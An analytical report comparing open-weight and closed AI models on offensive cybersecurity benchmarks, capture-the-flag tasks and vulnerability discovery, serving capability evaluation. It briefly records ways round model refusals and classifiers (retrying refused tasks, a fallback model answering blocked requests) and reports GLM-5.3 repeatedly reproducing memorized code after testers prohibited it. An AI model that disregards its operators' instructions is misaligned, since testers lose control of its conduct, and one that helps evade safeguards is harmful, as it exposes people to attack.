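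The true effect may be smaller, because Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model kept its earlier successes and got a second attempt at its failures as well as a larger budget. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest human time that *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists for any of the seven benchmarks is 6.8 hours.

Even so, a difference in token budget can easily outweigh a difference between models. If one tester gives a model two million tokens and another gives an equally good model ten million, the second model could appear to be most of a year ahead. Giving both models the same budget removes this error, but a low budget still understates recent models' lead over older ones, since AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. AISI keeps a limit on its time horizon tests because without one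 the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

The lag of open-weight models seems to depend less on the token budget. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the closed models that best matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed the same. More tokens presumably helped the open and closed models in each pair by similar amounts.

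### Converting months into task length

If the frontier horizon doubles every D months, it grows in proportion to 2^(t/D), where t is time in months. An open-weight model with a lag of L months has the horizon that the frontier had L months earlier. Dividing the current frontier horizon by the earlier one gives

capability ratio = 2^(L / D)

For GLM-5, the lag and the doubling time were both 5.7 months, so the ratio is 2. The table applies the formula to AISI's lags.

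| Open-weight models | Lag | Doubling time used | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | 8 months | 1.7–2.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months | 4.7 months | 1.8–2.8 |
| Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | 4.7 months | 2.4–4.4 |

The first two rows pair each lag with AISI's doubling-time estimate closest to that period. By this calculation, the ratio stayed about the same even though the lag shrank, because each month of lag represented more progress. A defender with a frontier model had less time before open-weight models caught up, but about the same advantage until then.

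The third row shows how much this conclusion depends on the doubling time. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months describes growth since late 2024, which includes all of 2025. If growth was already that fast, open-weight models were 2.4 to 4.4 times behind in 2025 and have since closed part of the gap. The true gap in 2025 was probably between the figures in the first and third rows, because an open-weight model from January 2025 with a lag of six months or more matched a closed model from mid-2024 at the latest, before the faster growth began.

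These ratios are easier to grasp as success rates. If a is 1, as in the earlier example, a model with half the frontier model's horizon succeeds 33% of the time on tasks where the frontier model succeeds 50% of the time. If the ratio is 2.8 instead of 2, the weaker model succeeds 26% of the time.

The calculation assumes that growth was steadily exponential throughout the lag, that the closed model in each match was on the trend, and that the lag and the doubling time come from the same kind of test. The last assumption fails for the upper estimate. Its seven-month lag comes from AISI's cyber ranges, but its doubling time comes from AISI's short tasks, because there are too few ranges to estimate a horizon from them. Statisticians also dispute the underlying method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 software tasks with different statistical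 models and questions how useful horizons are as a measure of capability.

A lag also doesn't directly measure the time before attackers benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of open-weight release, separates the lag between release dates from the time attackers take to switch models and from the attacks they then carry out. An open-weight model can match a closed one months before any criminal group adopts it. Defenders can also be slow to use the better model they already have, and the lag doesn't account for either delay.

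### Steps between closed generations

Closed models advance in steps rather than along a smooth curve. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model should have about 1.6 times the horizon of one released three months before it, but actual steps have varied widely.

| Step | Test | Older model | Newer model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | CVE-Bench | 40% | 80% | 6.0 |
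| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI's CTF suite | 27% | 76% | 8.6 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) to Mythos 5 (June 2026) | CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 36.7% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Irregular's ten long scenarios | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

The ratios come from different tests, so they rank the steps only roughly, and OpenAI ran the first two tests on its own models. But version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step. The step from 5 to 5.1 multiplied the odds by six or more, while Mythos 5, despite a name that suggests a new generation, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. The size of a step can also differ greatly between tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

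Mythos Preview's step up has caused the most argument. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the frontier scores on its cyber index since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than that line predicts (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's smart contract test, so the lead is best established for exploiting flaws and for long attacks.

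The same conversion gives a rough estimate of the size of this step. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, the step between them was worth nine months of ordinary progress, made up of those two months plus the seven extra. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that gives a ratio of 3.8, or 2.1 to 9.1 across Epoch AI's interval for the extra months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so it was probably also behind Mythos Preview by a factor of about 3.8. That is well above the 1.8 to 2.8 calculated from its lag, because that calculation leaves out Mythos Preview's jump above the trend. The 3.8 is only rough because it applies a doubling time from AISI's short tasks to a lead on Epoch AI's index.

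### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Some analysts saw no jump. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results, put Mythos Preview on the existing cyber trend or a few weeks ahead of it, and essentially level with GPT-5.5. AISI's early results also showed the two models close together. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, and concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cited AISI's scores on expert-level tasks, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, to argue that limiting access to one model gains little time because the general level of ability had already spread.

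These results came from an early, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed the 32-step range in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is for the April version. The early checkpoint, like GPT-5.5, was perhaps three months ahead of trend, so roughly four months of ordinary progress separated the two versions of Mythos Preview.

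Ten runs per model are too few to establish whether there was a jump in capability. Two equally capable models with nine successes between them in twenty runs would split those successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, gives stronger evidence of a jump. The argument that restriction gained little time is therefore much weaker for the April version.

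### Why a lag is a poor forecast after a jump

A lag counts only closed models that open-weight models have already matched, so after a jump it can leave out most of the gap.

Suppose open-weight models had been trailing closed models by a steady four months when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, seven months ahead of trend. On the old trend, closed models would have reached its level in November 2026. Open-weight models that stayed on their own old trend would reach it in March 2027, for a lag of eleven months. With Epoch AI's interval, that date could fall anywhere from November 2026 to September 2027. But if open-weight developers could reproduce the jump as quickly as earlier advances, they would match Mythos Preview in August 2026, and the lag would stay at four months. The four-month lag that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 in the summer was consistent with either outcome.

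On exploit development, the faster outcome nearly happened. GLM-5.2, released in June, was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 almost matched it in August. Open-weight models can evidently also improve sharply from one release to the next, at least on one kind of task.

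## How far apart are the models on capture-the-flag and other short tasks?

In the summer of 2026, the best open-weight model was about as good at short hacking tasks as the best closed models had been four months earlier. Closed models had improved a lot in those months, and the strongest of them solved almost 80% more of the hard puzzles in one large test than the best open-weight model did.

### How the tasks work

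Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions in which teams race to solve security puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) adapted 40 of these tasks for AI models. The model gets a short description of the goal, some files and often a connection to a server with a deliberate weakness. To succeed, it must submit the flag, a string of characters it should be able to get only by solving the puzzle. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group.

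A program scores each answer automatically by comparing the submitted string with the correct one. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a similar collection of student-level puzzles, points out that this also makes the tasks useful for training, since a model can try a puzzle repeatedly and learn from whether it found the flag. A developer could therefore raise a model's CTF scores by training it on many such puzzles, without improving its ability to carry out real attacks as much.

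Testers can also grade the puzzles by difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used the time the first human team took to solve each puzzle in the original competition, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Because the tasks are short, testers can run hundreds of them, which reduces the effect of luck. On cyber ranges, by contrast, a model's score is often based on ten runs of a single scenario.

### AISI's 70 tasks

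AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models used 70 short tasks from its suite of 96 so that it could include results from earlier models. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst has | 18 |
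| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model made five attempts at every task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 raised its overall average by making up for failures on hard tasks with successes on easy ones.

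The evidence is weakest at the expert level, where each of the eight tasks is worth 12.5 percentage points. For a model that succeeds on half of its 40 attempts, the standard error is about 8 points if the attempts are independent and about 18 points if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 could easily differ by 15 or 20 points on expert tasks in general and still score about the same on these eight.

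Frontier models have also made their largest recent gains on expert tasks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is less certain than GLM-5.2's. AISI judged the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. From the same results, Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That would make the lag five to eight months. Safeguards made little difference to the score. The model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

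Open-weight models compare better when both sides spend the same amount. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus 4.5 run cost as much as about 45 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs. Extra attempts help on tasks that a model sometimes solves, but not on tasks it never solves. The cost figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

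### CTF-Archive

CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark, built from 285 difficult puzzles, shows how far open-weight models are from the strongest closed ones. Each model could use up to one million tokens per puzzle. The table combines CAISI's results from May and July 2026.

| Model | Kind | Solved | Puzzles out of 285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, April 2026 | 70.5% | 201 |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted-access, April 2026 | 65.6% | 187 |
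| Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous-generation | 48.4% | 138 |
| Opus 4.6 | Closed, February 2026 | 46% | 131 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, June 2026 | 39.3% | 112 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight, April 2026 | 32% (estimated) | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Small closed model | 32% | 91 |

The widest gap in the table is between two groups of closed models. Opus 4.8 was 9 percentage points ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2 but 17 behind Mythos Preview and 22 behind GPT-5.5. It was also closer to GLM-5.2 when measured in odds. If safeguards did not get in the way, a buyer would have gained much less by choosing Opus 4.8 over GLM-5.2 for this kind of work than by choosing GPT-5.5. At the bottom of the table, DeepSeek's largest model did no better than a small, cheap one from OpenAI.

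When Claude Fable 5.2's classifiers block a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was only modestly ahead of the best open-weight model in July, and Z.ai and Moonshot AI have both released stronger models since. An unvetted Fable subscriber may therefore have no advantage over someone running the newest open-weight model, at least on short tasks.

The CTF-Archive results for GLM-5.2 are roughly consistent with AISI's. The model was about 7 percentage points behind Opus 4.6, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so GLM-5.2 could be equal to Opus 4.6 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.5's 5-point lead over Mythos Preview is also within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, so the advance in exploit development that set it apart in April hardly shows on capture-the-flag puzzles.

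The benchmark's puzzles are public, which is a weakness. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) describes the source of CAISI's puzzles, an Arizona State University project of the same name that preserves challenges from past competitions so that students can keep practicing on them. People often publish solutions after a competition, and a model's training data may include some of them. This could raise the scores of both open-weight and closed models, so its effect on the gap is unclear.

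### How Cybench stopped showing a gap

Cybench shows how quickly a set of puzzles can stop being useful for comparing models. In the original 2024 test, eight models each had one attempt at each of 40 tasks, with a limit of 15 steps per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5% and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model in the test, 7.5%. The best closed model therefore solved seven tasks and the best open-weight model three, which is too few to measure the gap well. Without hints, no model solved any task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes to solve.

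Zhang and colleagues also split the tasks into intermediate questions. These separated the models more clearly than final scores did, as partial credit can when a test is too hard for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 43.9% of the questions and Llama 3.1 405B answered 20.5%.

By late 2025 the scores had moved to the middle of the scale, where a test separates models best. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, gave these results on Cybench:

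- GPT-5 (closed): 73.5%
- gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model): 49.5%
- Claude Opus 4 (closed): 46.9%
- Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight): 40.0%

GPT-5 was 24 percentage points ahead of the best open-weight model, and that model had already caught up with Opus 4.

A few months later, Cybench no longer separated the top models. *Section 3*, an online digest of Anthropic's own test results, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the 35 tasks that Anthropic could run. On CTF-Archive, the two models were almost 20 percentage points apart. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks, so it would probably have scored close to 100% on Cybench too. Anyone relying on Cybench would then have concluded that open-weight models had caught up. CAISI now lists Cybench as a historical benchmark and uses it only as one input to its overall cyber scores.

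OpenAI's set of professional-level puzzles is also nearly saturated. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3%, but a puzzle counts as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 24% of its attempts would reach the same score.

CTF-Archive is not yet saturated, since the best model in CAISI's July results still failed on 30% of the puzzles. But in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, calls public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and says the company had reached that view by the end of 2025. He was describing Armadin's own agents, which had extra training and help from human experts. Their results show that a standard test can understate what a determined user can get from a model, especially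 an open-weight one that anyone can train further.

### Private tasks and the autumn 2026 models

Private puzzles avoid the problem of published solutions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the company's own private set, Atomic Tasks. Experts design each task to test one basic skill.

In autumn 2026 Irregular used this set to compare GPT-6 Astra with the previous-generation GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Its average success rate was 100% on tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol. On the third group, which tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Because Astra already scores 100% on the other two groups, evasion is the only one in which a gap between frontier models could still become visible.

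Open-weight models seem to be much further behind on these tasks than on AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved three tasks. If the set was about the same size as the one Astra was tested on, GLM-5.2 solved one task in seven, compared with nine in ten for Astra. Part of the difference is because Astra is several months newer. Irregular's tasks may also be harder than most of AISI's, more than half of which need three years' experience or less.

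Kimi K3 did better. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on Atomic Tasks, including browser exploitation and attacks on cryptography, though UK AISI and CAISI ran no short tasks in their joint assessment of the model. Irregular concludes that open-weight models now lag more in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge.

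### What short tasks leave out

A puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution, and it usually includes a strong hint about where to look. A real attacker has no such guarantee or hint, and may spend days on a system with no usable flaw. Puzzles also test skills one at a time, so a model can do well on them without being able to combine those skills into a longer attack.

Clark suspects that open-weight models are especially prone to this weakness because they generalize less well than closed ones. But Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the same weakness in GPT-5.2-Codex, an older closed model from OpenAI, which performed well on separate tasks but completed none of the company's long attack scenarios. Doing well on puzzles and badly on long attacks may be typical of models at a certain level of ability, whether or not their weights are open.

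Reliability on single steps can't be the whole explanation either. If a long scenario were just ten short tasks in a row, a model with a 94% success rate on each would complete it 54% of the time, and a model with a 100% rate would never fail. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average in two of Irregular's three groups of short tasks but succeeded in only 59% of its attempts at long scenarios. Unless those scenarios depend heavily on evasion, they must require something that the short tasks don't measure, such as keeping track of a plan or recovering from a mistake.

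Short tasks are still a good guide to how much a model helps an unskilled attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments in which people had eight hours to solve hard CTF puzzles with help from chatbots based on frontier models from August 2025. Both novices and people with technical backgrounds found the puzzles very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them by handing them to an AI agent. Open-weight models lag by only four or five months on short tasks, so they can probably solve many of these puzzles too, and the gap to the frontier no longer gives defenders much protection at that level of difficulty.

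## How far apart are the models at finding unknown vulnerabilities?

Open-weight models are roughly level with previous-generation closed models at finding flaws, and they do best when told where to look. The strongest closed models seem to be well ahead at searching real code for subtle flaws. Evidence for that lead is thin, because few tests run open-weight and frontier models on the same code, and the main ones leave out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) notes that most research on AI agents and software flaws uses closed models, and that evidence on open-weight models is scarce.

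### Why discovery is hard to score

Recall and precision measure how well a model finds flaws. Recall is the share of a program's flaws that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct. Nobody can calculate recall for software in real use, because the total number of flaws is unknown. To measure precision, experts have to check every report, and they may disagree about whether a bug is a security flaw.

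Testers can plant flaws to create an answer key, but these may be easier to find than the mistakes programmers make. They can also reuse published flaws, but a model may have seen those flaws or their fixes in training. Existing answer keys are also often wrong. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites a study of commonly used collections of flawed code in which 20–71% of the labels were inaccurate and 17–99% of the samples were duplicates. If a fifth of the samples labeled as flawed were sound, a perfect model would appear to miss a fifth of the flaws.

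### Memorized code

*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) measured how much familiarity with the software helps. Its benchmark uses real flaws in the business logic of applications, meaning the rules about what users may do, and removes names and other cues that would identify the software. The best system found 23.11% of the flaws. For a selected group of flaws, restoring the cues raised the discovery rate by 19.58 percentage points.

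Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. Memory especially helps when testers have planted the flaws, because a model that remembers the original code can detect what has changed. It helps much less with a flaw that was always in the software, since the remembered copy contains the same flaw. GLM-5.3's score may therefore overstate its ability to find unknown flaws in the same programs.

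The 80% figure doesn't show how much the score overstates ability, because in some runs the remembered code only confirmed the answer. If all the runs that drew on memory would have succeeded without it, the score is accurate. If they would all have failed, the true success rate is about a fifth of the measured one. Two models with the same score could therefore differ up to fivefold in how well they find flaws in unfamiliar code.

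Memorized code makes it hard to compare open-weight and closed models, even though Irregular has seen closed models use it too. The comparison is fair only if both models know the code equally well, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. Newer models also have an advantage on old flaws, because their training data may include fixes that came out after an older model's training ended. Telling a model not to use memorized code doesn't solve the problem. Help Net Security reports that in a separate set of tests, Irregular prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using new, private or disguised code.

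### CyberGym

The most widely quoted sign of a small gap comes from CyberGym. In August 2026, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, the highest of the eight models it listed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts Anthropic's restricted-access Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives that score to "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The label suggests that another model answered the requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. If so, 83.8% may understate what Mythos 5 can do.

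The difference between 84.5% and 83.8% is about 11 tasks out of 1,507. Each score has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so the result is a tie. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 through the benchmark once, with no time limit. As of August 18, its score was not on the benchmark's public leaderboard, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

CyberGym also doesn't measure discovery. In the main version of the test, the agent receives the program's code and a written description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it (*CyberGym*, 2025). A model searching for unknown flaws would have to work out the information in that description itself. The benchmark has four levels of help. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older closed model, one agent succeeded on 3.45% of tasks at the level with the least help, 9.36% at the next level and 17.12% at the level with the most.

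The benchmark is also nearly saturated. The best score was about 20% in June 2025, and the eight models in Z.ai's table all scored between 77.2% and 84.5%. Epoch AI suspects that the practical maximum is well below 100%, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other. If any crash counted, frontier models would succeed more than 95% of the time. So in many of the remaining failures, the model probably crashed the program through a different flaw, which would be useful in a real search. On ExploitBench, which is far from saturated, GLM-5.3 scored well below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own table.

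Training may account for some of GLM-5.3's score. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks specifically to improve its ability to find vulnerabilities. The skill is still real, but a model trained on similar tasks may do worse on other kinds of discovery.

### Small models and the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous

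When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased flaws the model had found in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in another, OpenBSD. AISLE, a company that builds an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, responded by testing small, cheap models on the same flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested recognized the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

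AISLE had isolated the function containing the flaw and explained where its input came from, so the models did not have to search for the function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received very detailed context, including hints about what kinds of bug to look for. The OpenBSD flaw was harder even with that help. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B worked out the full problem, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B declared the code secure.

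The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader's challenge, AISLE gave six of them both the flawed FreeBSD function and the fixed version, three times each. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. A model that called everything vulnerable would have done just as well on the flawed code. Perhaps one function in a thousand in a real program has a security flaw. At that rate, a model that raised false alarms on two thirds of sound functions would produce more than 600 false alarms for every real flaw.

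AISLE then ran a harder test with a simple scanner that examines one file at a time and has a model review each finding in several rounds. Fort's *System Over Model* gives the results for six models. Each had to find the flaw in a whole file (1,653 lines for FreeBSD), and most had three tries.

| Model | Kind | Showcased FreeBSD flaw found | Fixed version passed | New FreeBSD bug found | OpenSSL flaw found |
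|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Open-weight | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Small closed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Small closed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

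GPT-OSS-120B did almost as well as GPT-5.4, a much more expensive closed model. The review rounds also seem to have helped, since GPT-OSS-20B had wrongly flagged the fixed function in all three earlier runs and now passed it every time. But a model passed the fixed version if it did not report the flaw that had been fixed, so the test ignored other false alarms in the same file.

AISLE's choice of flaws also favored small models. AISLE picked the flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because the scanner detected it most reliably. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had found in OpenSSL. GPT-5.4 nano had originally found the new FreeBSD bug, so a weak model was already known to be capable of finding it. The comparison did not include Mythos Preview. The results show that small models can find some important flaws, but not what share of flaws they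 can find.

The new FreeBSD bug came from a scan of the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. This was real discovery, because nobody told the model where to look. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE's staff checked the 30 to 40 ranked highest with the help of stronger coding assistants. Several were real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. However, the scanning model was small and closed rather than open-weight.

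An independent rerun with open-weight models had mixed results. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Both models at first appeared to miss the showcased flaw. GPT-OSS-20B had failed in one of AISLE's three runs, so a miss is not surprising, but someone scanning an unfamiliar program would not know to run the scanner again.

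AISLE's later, larger benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (2026), contains 95 real flaws that AISLE's own AI system had found, and it specifies which files each model should examine. A simple scanner found up to 65 of the flaws, depending on which of ten models it used. Five of the models were open-weight and five were small closed models, so the results don't include a frontier model for comparison. Because an AI system had already found every flaw, the set is probably easier than a random sample of unknown flaws.

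Other security researchers have also found small gaps, mostly in comparisons with older closed models. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios built from flaws the testers had found themselves. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* compared eight models in the same software on the same code and found open-weight models narrowly behind the best frontier ones. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a researcher replicated some of the showcased Mythos findings using generally available commercial models in a specialized workflow. The software around a model clearly matters a lot, so a defender with a weaker model and good software can sometimes do better than one with only a stronger model.

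### curl's experience

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, provides a test on real code that experts had already examined closely. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a scan of 178,000 lines of code with Mythos Preview in May. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms. Stenberg saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found flaws to a much higher degree than earlier tools.

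Those earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. But as Stenberg points out, they searched first, when there were more bugs and easier ones to find. If they had already found nearly everything, even a far better model would have had little left to find. A fair test would have run Mythos Preview and an older model separately on the code as it was before any AI tool had examined it.

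Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a scanning service run by Anthropic, which reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. Unless all five confirmed flaws were in code written since May, the Mythos Preview scan had missed some. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, so the November results can't show whether newer models have improved.

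The November scan also shows that precision depends on who judges the reports. Only 11% of them were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, but 91% described a real problem. curl had raised its threshold for vulnerabilities during the year, so more of the same reports would probably have qualified in May.

### A Security's test

Two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed models in a test that the Israeli company A Security published on November 23, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model, also found 86%. The other four closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, found fewer.

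A Security generated new web applications for the test and planted 14 flaws in each, along with defenses like those on real websites. The models could not have memorized the answers, which is a clear advantage over tests built on open-source code. But DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5.3 and Gemini, 93% to 86%, amounts to one flaw in a single application, or 13 of 14 rather than 12.

All the models worked from the same list of 100 leads and had to determine which were real flaws and prove it. The test did not cover the search that produced the list, so the result is evidence about checking suspected flaws, not finding them. DeepSeek also strayed from its instructions more often, reporting findings outside the assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models.

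GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over its three runs. Gemini had the same success rate per run but never got above 93% in total, because it kept missing the same flaws. Repeated runs can therefore partly compensate for a model's weakness, but only if it misses different flaws in different runs.

The test included no Anthropic model, and the strongest OpenAI model named in the results is the previous-generation GPT-5.6 Sol. The results show that cheap open-weight models can compete with mid-range and older closed models at checking leads in web applications, but they could still be far behind frontier models.

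### Project Glasswing and the effect of spending

The main real-world evidence for a larger gap comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

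Participants also praised the model. According to Epoch AI's summary, Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Anthropic emphasizes that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. Their age shows that people and older tools had missed them, but not that earlier AI models would have missed them if someone had run those models on the same code.

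Epoch AI's main objection is that spending rose at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had its own program, Daybreak. The number of flaws found depends on both how much people spend on searching and how many flaws the model finds per dollar. If the organizations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as they had in 2025, they could have found 3.6 times as many flaws with no improvement in the model. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good, and that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is on the same budget.

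There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and curl's maintainers noted that it raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could combine minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which of those bugs to fix first. These advantages save experts' time even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

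Not all frontier models have this advantage. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight of them and found that they had high false-positive rates when reading source code. The study could control false positives only by adding an automatic step that confirmed each finding. Open-weight models can use such a step too, which may narrow this part of the gap.

### The same code and the same instructions

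*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, avoids the problem of unequal effort by giving every model the same instructions. It compares models on real flaws in open-source code, all of which are missing checks on whether a user is allowed to access a particular piece of data. These flaws involve no suspicious command to look for, so finding them requires working out who should have access to what.

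| Model | Kind | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed, previous-generation | 23.5% | 80.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 16.0% | 82.6% |
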